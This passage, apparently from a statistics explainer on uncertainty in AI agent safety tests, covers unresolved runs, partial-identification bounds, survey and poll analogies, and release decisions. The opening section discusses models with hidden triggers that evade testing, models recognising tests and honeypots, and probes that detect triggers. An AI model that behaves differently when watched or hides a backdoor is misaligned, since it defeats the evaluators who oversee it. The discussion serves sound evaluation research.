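Srivastava considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one unless a hidden trigger is present. The trigger occurs in a share ε of test cases and a larger share δ of cases in use. The evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. In m independent tests, the chance of never meeting the trigger is (1 − ε)^m. If that happens, the safe and the unsafe model leave identical records, and any estimate of the harm rate in use must be wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava proves that, for whichever model the evaluator estimates less well, the expected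 error is at least

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m,

where L is the difference between the harm rates with and without the trigger.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test case in 10,000 but in half of all cases in use, and the model does harm whenever the trigger appears and never otherwise. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of seeing no harm. If they see none, the exact 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 0.3%. That limit is valid for the test conditions, but the true harm rate in use is 50%. Srivastava's formula gives an expected error of at least 11 percentage points for the harm rate in use, whatever method the evaluator uses.

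Running more tests makes finding the trigger more likely. If the trigger appears in one test case in 1,000, about 3,000 tests give a 95% chance of encountering it, by the same arithmetic as the exact limits for clean records. But the evaluator does not know ε in advance, and no number of tests can reveal δ, because δ depends on who uses the model and in what situations. Even someone who knew the model's exact harm rates with and without the trigger would know only that its harm rate in use lay between them.

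Evaluators can choose each test based on earlier results instead of drawing cases at random, but Srivastava shows that in the worst case this doesn't help them find the trigger. (The guaranteed error in that proof is much smaller, because it depends on ε instead of δ.) If the trigger relies on a cryptographic secret that the evaluator cannot compute, no feasible amount of testing will find it, even if it is present in every case in use.

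These worst-case results do not show that any existing model hides its behaviour in this way, but there are milder reasons to take the possibility seriously. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, which a model would need to do to behave differently under test. Barnett and Thiergart make a related argument about *honeypots*, tests that give a model an apparent chance to do harm unnoticed. These tests reveal a problem if the model takes the chance, but a model may decline because it has recognised the test.

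To work around the limits of testing, Srivastava proposes examining cases from actual use with a *probe*, a classifier that looks for the trigger in the model's internal workings. The developer then estimates how often the trigger occurs by correcting the probe's verdicts for its sensitivity and specificity, using the same formula as for an AI judge. If both are 90%, Srivastava's theorem guarantees that about 62,000 cases from use and as many from testing are enough to estimate the harm rate within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The theorem assumes that the probe's error rates are known. A developer who measured them on test cases would have to assume that they also held in use, and the AI judges in AgentRewardBench show how much such rates can change between kinds of cases.

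## What goes wrong when one interval is presented as the other?

If the evaluator publishes 4.4% with its bootstrap interval of 3.1% to 5.8% and doesn't mention the 100 unresolved runs, readers will take the interval to cover all the uncertainty about the harm rate. How badly this misleads them depends on how many of the unresolved runs ended in harm. If 15% did, the true harm rate is 0.04 + 0.10 × 0.15, or 5.5%.

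From one test to the next, the complete-case estimate varies around 4.44%, the harm rate among resolved runs. It is therefore 1.06 percentage points too low on average. With 900 resolved runs, the standard error is 0.69 points, so the gap is 1.54 standard errors. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, and under a normal approximation it contains the true rate with probability

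Φ(1.96 − 1.54) − Φ(−1.96 − 1.54) ≈ 66%.

More runs make this worse:

| Runs | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Typical interval | Chance of containing 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69 points | 1.5 | 3.1% to 5.8% | 66% |
| 4,000 | 0.34 points | 3.1 | 3.8% to 5.1% | 13% |
| 16,000 | 0.17 points | 6.1 | 4.1% to 4.8% | under 0.01% |

Quadrupling the number of runs halves the standard error but leaves the gap of 1.06 points unchanged. The interval is centred on the wrong value, so in the smallest test it often contains the true rate only because it is wide. At about 1,630 runs, it has a 50% chance of containing the true rate. In almost every miss, the whole interval lies below the true harm rate.

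Coverage still falls when the two groups of runs differ less, but it takes more runs to do so. If 10% of unresolved runs were harmful, coverage would fall from 87% at 1,000 runs to 10% at 16,000. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar weakness, since it ended below the estimates from the other two ways of scoring the cheating runs.

Dominitz and Manski (2024) derive the same pattern for election polls in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*. The largest possible bias from people who don't respond stays the same however many others do. They quote the survey researchers Groves and Lyberg, who suspect that statisticians concentrate on variance because they have the best tools for it.

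### Very large vaccine surveys

Evaluators rarely learn the true harm rate, so they seldom find out how far off an interval was. Vaccination surveys are an exception because health authorities count the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys with the records of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. All three asked American adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The margins in the table follow approximately from the sample sizes and the effect of weighting:

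| Survey | Responses per wave | Approximate 95% margin | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 | ±0.2 points | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 | ±0.8 points | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 | ±3.4 points | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Census survey's intervals missed that figure in almost every wave. The Facebook survey's error was about seventy times its margin of error. Even if the CDC's count was off by 5%, the Facebook survey overestimated uptake by at least 14 percentage points.

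Bradley and colleagues split the error of a survey into three factors:

error = data defect correlation × √((N − n) / n) × standard deviation of the outcome,

where N is the size of the population and n the number of responses. The *data defect correlation* measures how strongly a person's answer is related to whether the survey records it. In a random sample, this correlation is practically zero. But with 250,000 responses from roughly 250 million adults, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of just 0.01 produces an error of about 16 points.

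They also calculated that a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people would have been as accurate as the Facebook survey in April 2021. This is plausible, since a random sample of nine people has a standard error of up to 17 percentage points.

One cause was that the Facebook survey recruited active Facebook users. Even after weighting, it underrepresented adults without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, and these adults were less likely to be vaccinated. The evaluator of the AI agent is in a better position because they know exactly how many runs have no outcome. But the bias arises in the same way, from a difference between recorded and unrecorded cases that the interval does not account for.

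Surveys in other countries had similar problems. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys with a benchmark for vaccination among people aged 18 to 59. The benchmark fell outside the confidence interval in 29 of them, and the median error was 9.8 points. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, while one with 2,700 responses had an average error of 14%.

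### Election polls

Elections also reveal the truth, and they do so for many polls at once. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, collected 4,221 polls from the last three weeks before 608 US state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. A poll of 800 people typically states a margin of ±3.5 points. That margin is about two standard errors, so it implies a typical miss of about 1.8 points. The actual typical miss (the root mean square error) was 3.5 points, about twice as large. In the table, "expected" means what random sampling alone would produce:

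| Office | Expected typical error | Actual typical error | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 2.0 points | 3.7 points | 73% | 2.1 points |
| Governor | 2.1 points | 3.9 points | 74% | 2.3 points |
| President | 2.0 points | 2.5 points | 88% | 1.2 points |

The last column is the average size of the error that polls of the same election had in common, whichever candidate it favoured. Polls can share an error because pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups and use similar methods to predict who will vote. Combining polls doesn't remove this error. If each of ten independent polls has a sampling error of 2 points, their average has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, but a shared bias of 2 points remains 2 points.

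Part of the excess error was sampling uncertainty that the pollsters had underestimated. Most used the formula for a simple random sample even when they weighted the answers. For some leading polls, allowing for the weights would have increased the standard errors by 30%. Voters changing their minds probably explains little of the excess error, because the polls' typical error was about the same a month before an election as a week before.

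Other collections of polls give similar results. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, about 23% of 10,443 general-election polls from 1998 to 2025 missed by more than their theoretical margin, when 5% should have. *Election polls are 95% confident but only 60% accurate, study finds* (2020) reports that Don Moore and Aditya Kotak analysed 1,400 polls from 11 election cycles and found that, for polls taken a week before the election, the outcome was within the stated interval only 60% of the time. Pollsters would have had to double their margins to reach 95%, according to Counts in the University of California's account of the study.

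The factor of two only summarizes how these polls turned out, so doubling the margin is not a reliable remedy elsewhere. A reader of *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about the study of 4,221 polls, objected that bias does not typically scale with sample size. A co-author of the study agreed that using the factor of two as a general rule would be problematic. The AI agent example shows why. If 15% of unresolved runs were harmful, a doubled margin would contain the true rate in 99% of tests with 1,000 runs, 80% with 4,000 and about 1% with 16,000.

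### Reading the bounds as a 95% interval

A reader can also make the opposite mistake and take "4% to 14%" for a 95% interval if it appears where reports usually print one. The range has no fixed coverage, because how often it contains the true rate depends on what share of the unresolved runs were harmful. If none were, the true rate is at the lower bound, and the estimated lower bound is too high in about half of all tests, so the range contains the true rate only about 50% of the time. If 15% were harmful, it contains the true rate about 99% of the time. Its coverage happens to be 95% only when about 10% or 82% were harmful.

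Mistaking the range of 4% to 14% for a 95% confidence interval can also lead a reader to miscalculate the effect of more runs. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the reader might infer a standard error of 2.6 points and expect four times as many runs to halve the range to 6.5% to 11.5%, which excludes the true rate of 5.5%. With that many runs, the actual bounds would still be about 4% and 14%.

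### Reading the bounds as a flat distribution

Some readers will suppose that every value in the range is equally likely because nothing favours any of them. But the result depends on how they divide up the unresolved runs. They might treat the 100 runs as one group and regard every number of harmful runs from 0 to 100 as equally likely. They could instead sort them into ten groups of ten, or consider each run separately, and apply the same rule within each group:

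| Grouping of the 100 unresolved runs | Middle 95% of the harm rate in the test |
|---|---|
| One group | 4.3% to 13.7% |
| Ten groups of ten | 7.0% to 11.0% |
| Each run separately | 8.0% to 10.0% |

The second and third rows assume that the groups are independent. The range shrinks by more than three quarters from the first row to the last, without any new information about the runs, and the last two rows exclude the true rate of 5.5%. A flat distribution is therefore an additional assumption about the unresolved runs, and its percentiles can fail to cover the bounds, as Chen, Christensen and Tamer's simulations showed.

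### Reading the midpoint as a best guess

Dominitz and Manski show that, with unlimited data and no knowledge of the missing outcomes, the midpoint of the bounds is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error. In the example, the midpoint of 9% can be wrong by at most 5 points (apart from sampling error), while the complete-case estimate of 4.4% could be 9.6 points too low.

That makes the 9% midpoint a cautious choice, but not necessarily a probable value. If the true rate is 5.5%, the midpoint is 3.5 points too high, while the complete-case estimate is only 1.1 points too low.

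The difference is easiest to see when almost all outcomes are missing. Dominitz and Manski describe a New York Times/Siena poll from the summer of 2024 to which 1,532 people responded, about 1.4% of the voters called. Of those who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump. Without any assumption about the people who did not respond, his support could be anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%, a range with a midpoint of 50.1%. If 90% of the respondents had preferred him, the midpoint would have been 50.5%. At this response rate, a pollster who reported the midpoint as a best guess would report a near tie in practically every election.

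The poll stated a sampling margin of ±2.8 points. Dominitz and Manski propose reporting a *total margin of error*, the square root of the largest possible mean squared error, and their formula gives 49 points for this poll. Comparisons of past state polls with election results suggest that typical errors are far smaller than this worst case, but most safety tests have no comparable record of outcomes.

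### Counting unresolved runs as safe

An evaluator might divide the 40 harmful runs by all 1,000 runs and report 4.0%, with an ordinary interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. This counts every unresolved run as safe, although it looks more complete than dropping them. If the true rate is 5.5%, an interval calculated this way contains it in only about 32% of tests, compared with 66% for the complete-case interval.

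The method also makes an agent look safer when its logs get worse. If reviewers failed to resolve 300 runs instead of 100 and the harm rate among the rest stayed the same, they would find about 31 harmful runs, and the reported rate would fall to 3.1%.

The protocol in *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models, never counts an unavailable score as zero. If a score is still missing after several attempts, the analysis uses the full permitted range, from 1 to 10, and carries that range through to the final bounds. For the AI agent, the same approach would mean reporting the worst-case bounds.

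### Calling a spread of opinions a bound

Suppose three AI judges classify 6, 9 and 14 of the 100 unresolved logs as harmful. Adding the 40 known cases gives harm rates of 4.6%, 4.9% and 5.4%. An evaluator would be wrong to report that the rate is "bounded between 4.6% and 5.4%", because those are only the lowest and highest of three estimates. If 15 of the unresolved runs were harmful, the rate in the test would be 5.5%, which is outside that range. In the Slovenian survey, the plebiscite result also fell outside the range of estimates from the four models that fitted the data perfectly.

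Adding more judges doesn't necessarily narrow the range of possible harm rates. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies panels of language models that classify cases whose true labels are unknown. If the models' errors can depend on one another in any way, and there are no outside restrictions, the verdicts are compatible with any true share of harmful cases from 0% to 100%. The whole range remains possible even if we assume that the models report harm more often on average when it is present. The range narrows only with evidence from outside the panel, such as scores calibrated against known outcomes.

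### Adding the two widths in quadrature

An evaluator might combine the two half-widths in the example as if they were independent random errors, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The half-widths are 1.35 points for the bootstrap interval and 5 points for the bounds, so the result is √(1.35² + 5²), or 5.2 points. Around the midpoint of 9%, this gives an interval of 3.8% to 14.2%, only slightly wider than the bounds themselves. Imbens and Manski's method gives a combined interval of 3.0% to 15.8%.

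Quadrature works for independent random errors because they often partly cancel. The harm rate among unresolved runs doesn't vary randomly from test to test around the middle of its range. If all these runs are harmful, the true rate is at the upper bound in every test, and the evaluator needs the full allowance for sampling error there. The quadrature interval extends less than 0.2 points past that bound, which has a standard error of 1.1 points, so it would contain the true rate in only about 56% of tests.

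Dominitz and Manski's formula for the total margin of error also adds two squares. In the example, it gives about 5.2 points around the midpoint, almost the same as the quadrature result. But the formula describes the worst-case typical error of one estimate and doesn't give an interval with 95% coverage.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting different kinds of uncertainty separately. *Scoring What Matters* reports the variation between training runs with different random seeds as a range and never merges it into a confidence interval.

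### Filling in the missing outcomes

*Imputation* means replacing missing outcomes with predicted ones. An evaluator who assumes that outcomes are missing at random, and has no other information about the runs, will label about 4 or 5 of the 100 unresolved runs "harmful" and the rest "safe". The data now seem to contain 1,000 known outcomes. An ordinary interval around 4.4% then extends from 3.2% to 5.7%, which is narrower than the interval from the 900 resolved runs, even though imputation added no information.

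Analysts can correct this with *multiple imputation*, which fills in the data many times and accounts for the variation between the versions. The interval then returns to about 3.1% to 5.8%. This corrects the sampling part of the calculation but doesn't change the assumption. If 15% of unresolved runs are harmful, the interval still contains the true rate only about 66% of the time.

Manski (2016), in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, describes weights and imputations that assume conditionally random nonresponse as standard practice in official statistics. Weighting relies on this kind of assumption because each respondent stands in for similar people who did not respond. The Census vaccine survey weighted its answers by education, age, sex, race, state and other features, but still overestimated uptake by more than ten percentage points in late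 May 2021, so the weighting had not removed all the bias.

A prediction can still be useful if the analyst doesn't treat it as an outcome. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses a language model's measurements to narrow the bounds rather than to fill in the missing values. In an experiment with partly synthetic customer-service data, even simple measurements reduced the average width of the identification intervals by about 89%.

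### Ranking systems with different unresolved shares

Suppose agent A is the agent in the example, and reviewers resolve all 1,000 of agent B's runs and find 70 harmful. The complete-case rates are 4.4% for A and 7.0% for B. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.5 to 4.6 percentage points, so A appears to be safer. But if more than 30 of A's 100 unresolved runs were harmful, A did harm more often in the test than B. With 10,000 runs each and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to 1.9 to 3.2 points. The ranking would look almost certain, but it would still reverse if more than 30% of A's unresolved runs were harmful.

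Ranking by the midpoints of the bounds would put B ahead, at 7% against 9%, but this ranking is no better justified. In Ameur and colleagues' simulations, ranking agents by midpoints never recovered the correct order.

A comparison is safer when the same bias affects both sides. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note that a constant bias cancels out when pollsters track changes in a candidate's support. But the evaluator has to check that the bias is constant. The Facebook vaccine survey's error grew from a few points in January 2021 to 17 points in May, so the survey also exaggerated the increase in vaccinations.

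Its ranking of the US states by vaccination rate was also poor at first. Bradley and colleagues compared this ranking with the CDC's using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.31 in March 2021 and rose to 0.78 by May.

### Sentences that would expose the errors

A reader could catch each of these errors if the report included one plain sentence near the estimate, since a disclosure at the end is easy to miss. Dominitz and Manski describe a May 2024 New York Times article headlined "Trump Leads in Five Key States". Only about 1% of the voters the pollsters tried to reach took part in the poll, but the article mentioned this briefly near the end and did not discuss what it meant for the result.

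For the AI agent and the variations on its test, the sentences could be:

| Error | Sentence that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Offering the bootstrap interval as the whole uncertainty | "This interval allows for sampling error in 900 runs and leaves out 100 runs with unknown outcomes." |
| Reading the bounds as a 95% interval | "With more runs and the same shares, this range would still be 4% to 14%." |
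| Reading them as a flat distribution | "The test gives no probabilities for the values between 4% and 14%." |
| Reading the midpoint as a best guess | "The harm rate is 9% only if half of the unresolved runs ended in harm." |
| Counting unresolved runs as safe | "The 960 runs without a recorded harm include 100 that reviewers could not resolve." |
| Calling a spread of opinions a bound | "The highest figure, 5.4%, assumes that 14 of the 100 unresolved runs were harmful." |
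| Adding the widths in quadrature | "We treated the harm rate among unresolved runs as a random error that is independent of sampling error." |
| Treating imputed outcomes as known | "We filled in 100 of the 1,000 outcomes by assuming that unresolved runs are as harmful as resolved ones." |
| Ranking by complete-case intervals | "Agent A had 100 unresolved runs and agent B had none, and the order reverses if more than 30 of A's were harmful." |

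## Why does a decision need both intervals?

Suppose the developer will release the agent only if its harm rate is below 5%. After 1,000 runs, the bootstrap interval of 3.1% to 5.8% includes that limit, so the developer orders more runs. If the shares of safe, harmful and unresolved runs stay the same, 100,000 runs narrow the interval to 4.3% to 4.6%, and the agent seems to pass. But the bounds are still 4% to 14%, and nine tenths of that range is above the limit.

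The developer can calculate the *breakdown value*, the harm rate among unresolved runs at which the conclusion would change, to see how much the decision depends on those runs. Solving 0.04 + 0.10u = 0.05 gives u = 10%, so in the test of 1,000 runs, the agent exceeds the limit if more than 10 of the 100 unresolved runs are harmful. The breakdown value is 2.25 times the harm rate among resolved runs, so the earlier assumption that unresolved runs are at most three times as likely to be harmful would not be enough to show that the agent meets the limit.

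Sampling error lowers the breakdown value. The last column of the table gives the highest harm rate among unresolved runs at which a one-sided 95% upper limit on the overall rate is still below 5%:

| Runs | Bootstrap interval, resolved runs only | Breakdown value, allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1% to 5.8% | none |
| 10,000 | 4.0% to 4.9% | 6.8% |
| 100,000 | 4.3% to 4.6% | 9.0% |
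| Unlimited | 4.4% | 10% |

With 1,000 runs, the upper limit is 5.02% even if every unresolved run was safe, so the developer cannot clear the agent, whatever it assumes about those runs. With 10,000 runs, the developer can clear the agent only if it has good reason to think that fewer than 6.8% of the unresolved runs were harmful. Another 90,000 runs would raise that figure by only about two percentage points.

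### More runs or fewer unresolved outcomes

The developer can reduce sampling uncertainty by paying for more runs, or reduce identification uncertainty by paying reviewers to resolve outcomes. Tetenov (2009), in *Measuring Precision of Statistical Inference on Partially Identified Parameters*, shows that the better spending choice depends on how the developer measures precision. In his model, the quantity of interest is the sum of one part estimated from the data with standard error σ and another part known only to lie within P of zero.

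Earlier researchers mostly measured uncertainty by the length of a 95% confidence interval for the whole range. By that measure, cutting σ by one point is worth as much as cutting P by 1.96 points, however small σ already is. Using a 99% interval would further raise the value of extra runs relative to cutting P, even though nothing about the decision has changed.

Tetenov compared this with three other measures. Two describe the error of a single estimate in the worst case. The third is *regret*, the average loss from choosing the worse of two options. For the agent, P is 5 points and the standard error of the midpoint is about 0.75 points. The table applies his formulas, with regret measured in percentage points of harm above or below the limit:

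| Measure | Now | Twice as many runs | Half as many unresolved runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of 95% interval | 12.96 | 12.09 | 7.96 |
| Greatest root mean square error | 5.06 | 5.03 | 2.61 |
| Greatest mean absolute error | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| Greatest regret | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

Doubling the runs doesn't reduce the greatest regret. In the least favourable case, the range is centred exactly on the limit, so the true rate may be up to 5 points above or below it and the data look the same either way. A rule that releases the agent with probability q then risks a loss of 5q if the agent is bad and 5(1 − q) if it is good. The larger of these is at least 2.5, however precisely the developer knows the centre of the range. Tetenov proves that the greatest regret reaches this minimum once σ falls below about 0.8P. In the example, that threshold is 4 points, which takes only about 36 runs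 to reach.

Dominitz and Manski (2017), in *More Data or Better Data*, put a price on the choice. They compare a cheap survey in which a share π of people respond with an expensive one in which everybody does. If the cheap survey yields N known outcomes and the analyst reports the midpoint of the bounds, the greatest mean squared error is

[π²/N + (1 − π)²] / 4.

The worst-case mean squared error of an ordinary average of M fully known outcomes is 1/(4M). If π, the share of runs with known outcomes, is 90% in the cheap test, an unlimited number of cheap runs does no better by this measure than 100 fully resolved ones. If a resolved run costs $10 in the cheap test and $50 in the thorough one, the thorough test is better for any budget above $4,190, which buys about 84 thorough runs. In a blog post about the paper, Dominitz and Manski (2018) write that better data can become a wiser purchase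 than more data long before samples reach the thousands.

The idea goes back to a 1954 review of the Kinsey study of male sexual behaviour. The statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey argued that it was worth spending much more to interview one person who had refused than to interview someone new, because interviewing a refuser reduces the largest possible bias as well as the variance, which is all a new interview reduces. According to Manski, Cochran later played this down because he found the worst-case errors too large to be useful. His complaint has some force here, since all these calculations allow for the possibility that every unresolved run was harmful. A developer with good evidence against that possibility has less to gain from resolving outcomes.

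### When to stop running the agent

Tetenov's floor describes the least favourable agent, before anyone has seen data. A developer who already has results wants to know whether more runs could settle the case at hand. *Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find out. It studies causal effects that hidden factors make impossible to determine exactly, such as the effect of a drug when sicker patients are more likely to take it.

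The method starts with a confidence set, which contains all the data distributions that are plausible given the sample. Each distribution has its own identification interval. The values that appear in every interval form an inner region, which more data of the same kind will probably not remove. Values that appear in only some of the intervals might disappear as the sample grows. If the inner region contains the point where the decision changes, the decision would remain open even with unlimited data, with at least 95% probability for a 95% confidence set.

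A simple version for the agent moves each bound inward by 1.96 standard errors. After 1,000 runs, the inner region runs from 5.2%, the highest plausible value of the true lower bound, to 11.8%, the lowest plausible value of the true upper bound. The 5% limit is just outside this region, so more runs might still show that the lower bound exceeds 5% and the agent fails, but they are very unlikely to show that it passes. If the shares stay the same, the inner region includes 5% from about 1,500 runs onward, and the developer should then stop running the agent and start resolving outcomes.

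Rahman and colleagues need neural networks to approximate these regions in their harder problems. They assume the analyst knows which variables can influence which, and they tested the method on synthetic data and one real dataset about parents' work. When outcomes are missing from a safety test, the calculation requires only the two standard errors.

### Auditing half of the unresolved runs

The developer now picks 50 of the 100 unresolved runs at random and has experts reconstruct what happened, perhaps from server records that the reviewers did not have. In this random audit, the experts find 5 harmful runs and 45 safe ones. The estimated harm rate among unresolved runs is 10%, and the overall estimate is

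0.04 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 5.0%.

The variance of the 5% estimate has two parts. The first comes from sampling 1,000 runs. If each harmful run scores 1, each unresolved run 0.1 and each safe run 0, the variance of the average score is (0.04 + 0.10 × 0.1² − 0.05²)/1,000, or 0.0000385. The second comes from auditing only 50 unresolved runs and equals 0.10² × 0.1 × 0.9/50, or 0.000018. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 0.75 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 3.5% to 6.5%.

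Before the audit, the range was 4% to 14%, and more runs could not narrow it. After the audit, the whole interval comes from sampling, so it shrinks as the developer collects more runs and audits more of the unresolved ones. This is possible because the audited logs were chosen at random. If the experts had picked the 50 easiest logs, the other 50 might be quite different, and without further assumptions the bounds would be 4.5% to 9.5%.

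The audit also changes what the developer should do next. Auditing the remaining 50 runs would reduce the standard error from 0.75 to 0.69 points. Doubling the number of runs while still auditing only 50 unresolved ones would reduce it to 0.61. At 100,000 runs, it would be 0.43 points, almost all of it from the small audit, and it would stay near 0.43 until the experts looked at more logs.

Some identification uncertainty returns if the experts can't resolve every run they draw. If they had found 5 harmful runs, 35 safe ones and 10 they couldn't resolve, the harm rate among unresolved runs could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, and the overall rate from 5% to 7%, before accounting for sampling error. This range is still much narrower than the original one. As with audits of AI judges, the calculation assumes that the experts' verdicts are correct.

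### Choosing while the limit is inside the bounds

Sometimes an audit is impossible because the missing records no longer exist. The developer then has to decide whether to release the agent while the limit is still inside the bounds. To separate this problem from sampling error, suppose that the bounds of 4% and 14% are exact. Suppose also that releasing the agent brings a benefit of 5 units and each percentage point of harm subtracts 1 unit, so that release breaks even at the limit. Holding the agent back has a value of zero.

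| | Payoff if harm rate is 4% | Payoff if harm rate is 14% | Worst payoff | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +1 | −9 | −9 | 9 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A developer who follows the worst-case rule, or *maximin*, picks the option with the best worst payoff. A developer who follows *minimax regret* compares each option's payoff with the best possible payoff at each harm rate, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Both developers hold the agent. A developer who maximises expected value needs a prior for the harm rate among unresolved runs, and releases the agent if the average harm rate under that prior is below the limit.

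With these payoffs, each rule comes down to comparing one harm rate with the limit:

| Rule | Harm rate it uses | Limit 5% | Limit 10% | Limit 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 14% | Hold | Hold | Release |
| Minimax regret | 9% | Hold | Release | Release |
| Expected value, flat prior | 9% | Hold | Release | Release |
| Expected value, informed prior from earlier | 4.5% | Release | Release | Release |

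Sampling error can change these answers too. With only 1,000 runs, the combined interval extends to 15.8%, so a cautious developer would hold back the agent even at a limit of 15%.

The worst-case rule suits irreversible harms, and it gives the developer a reason to keep good logs, since every unresolved run counts against release. But it doesn't account for the size of the benefits, and it would hold back an agent with bounds of 1% to 5.1% as readily as one with bounds of 1% to 90%. It also assumes that holding back the agent is safe. If people would otherwise use an older agent that does harm in 8% of runs, the worst case has to include the harm from their continuing to use it.

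Manski favours minimax regret over conventional hypothesis tests because it counts both the mistake of releasing a harmful agent and the mistake of holding back a good one. But in a choice between two options like this one, it amounts to using the midpoint of the bounds, as if half of the unresolved runs were harmful. If a developer knows that logs mostly break off for ordinary technical reasons, that knowledge won't affect the decision unless they first use it to narrow the bounds.

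An expected-value calculation can use such knowledge directly. At the 5% limit, the developer releases the agent if they expect fewer than 10% of the unresolved runs to be harmful. This 10% threshold is the same breakdown value as before. But more runs can't correct a bad prior, as the two analysts' lasting disagreement showed.

The developer could also release the agent to only some users. Manski shows that when a planner can divide a population between two options, the minimax-regret choice is a mixture. By his formula, the developer would give the agent to 10% of users. If the harm rate is 4%, the regret is 90% of the 1-unit benefit of a full release, because 90% of users go without the agent. If the rate is 14%, the regret is 10% of the 9-unit loss from a full release. Either way it is 0.9 units, slightly less than the 1 unit from holding the agent back entirely. This result requires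 total harm to be proportional to the number of users. If one harmful run could affect everyone, limiting release to 10% of users offers much less protection.

Finite samples make the exact rules more complicated. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a result from Stoye (2012). When the gap between what a study measures and what the planner wants to know is small compared with the sampling error, the minimax-regret planner follows the estimate. As the gap grows, the planner randomises more, and if the gap is large enough, ignores the data. Yata (2021), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, derives exact rules for a wider class of problems and applies them to a school-building programme in Burkina Faso. A developer could hardly defend deciding at random whether to release an agent, but a partial release spreads the risk in a similar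 way.

None of these rules guarantees the right choice, even when the bounds are known exactly. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, points out that maximum regret stays above zero however large the sample. He therefore proposes judging a method by whether its maximum regret approaches the lowest value that the kind of data allows.

### Incredible certitude and inductive risk

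Manski calls an exact claim that rests on unsupported assumptions *incredible certitude*. One of his main examples in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which predicts the cost of proposed US laws for Congress. In March 2017, it predicted that a health-care bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The CBO said the estimate was uncertain but published no range. Manski suggests adding a low and a high figure to such predictions, and keeping a single figure within that range if the rules require one.

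His objection is practical as well as scientific. Someone who treats one possibility as certain sees no reason to pay for information or to spread risk. In the example, a developer who treats 4.4% as the harm rate would not commission an audit and would see no advantage in a partial release.

In his 2026 paper, Manski connects this to what philosophers call *inductive risk*, the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. The philosopher Heather Douglas has argued that scientists should consider the consequences of both errors when they decide how much evidence to require. Conventional tests don't do this well because they usually fix the chance of wrongly rejecting the starting hypothesis at 5% and accept a 10% to 20% chance of the opposite error, regardless of how much harm each error would do.

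Manski proposes measuring inductive risk by regret, which in a choice between two options is the probability of the wrong choice times the loss it causes. Suppose the developer releases the agent whenever the whole bootstrap interval is below 5%, while 15% of unresolved runs are in fact harmful and the true harm rate is 5.5%. Releasing the agent then causes a loss of 0.5 units, and a larger sample increases the regret. With 1,000 runs, the agent passes in about 15% of tests, so the regret is about 0.07 units. With 100,000 runs, it passes practically every time, and the regret rises to 0.5 units. If every unresolved run were harmful, the regret with 100,000 runs would be 9 units.

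Manski also objects to the assumption that scientists have to accept one hypothesis and reject the others. The developer can regard every harm rate from 4% to 14% as possible and still decide to hold the agent, audit it or release it to a few users, without first concluding that the rate is above or below the limit.

### The case for a single number

Many people who advise decision-makers think a decision needs a single number rather than an interval. Manski recalls the econometrician Jerry Hausman telling him in 1988, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." In a story about President Lyndon Johnson, an economist offers him a range, and he replies, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." An official has to approve or refuse a release, often by a fixed date, and an estimate of 4.4% seems to be enough to decide when the limit is 5%. A single number also lets the developer,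 the regulator and the insurer work from the same figure.

Manski found little evidence that people are unable to cope with uncertainty. He notes that extreme intolerance of uncertainty is a feature of an anxiety disorder that affects at most about 7% of people during their lives. That figure is weak evidence about officials, who can prefer a single number without having any disorder.

His other replies are stronger. He accepts that considering every possibility takes effort, and works out that an official can safely skip it only if already so confident in one possibility that considering the others could not improve the decision by enough to justify the effort. With the payoffs above, suppose an official calculates only the case of a 4.4% harm rate and otherwise knows only that all payoffs lie between −9 and +1. The official would have to be about 95% sure of that rate to rule out any gain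 from looking further. With 100 runs unresolved, the official has no basis for such confidence.

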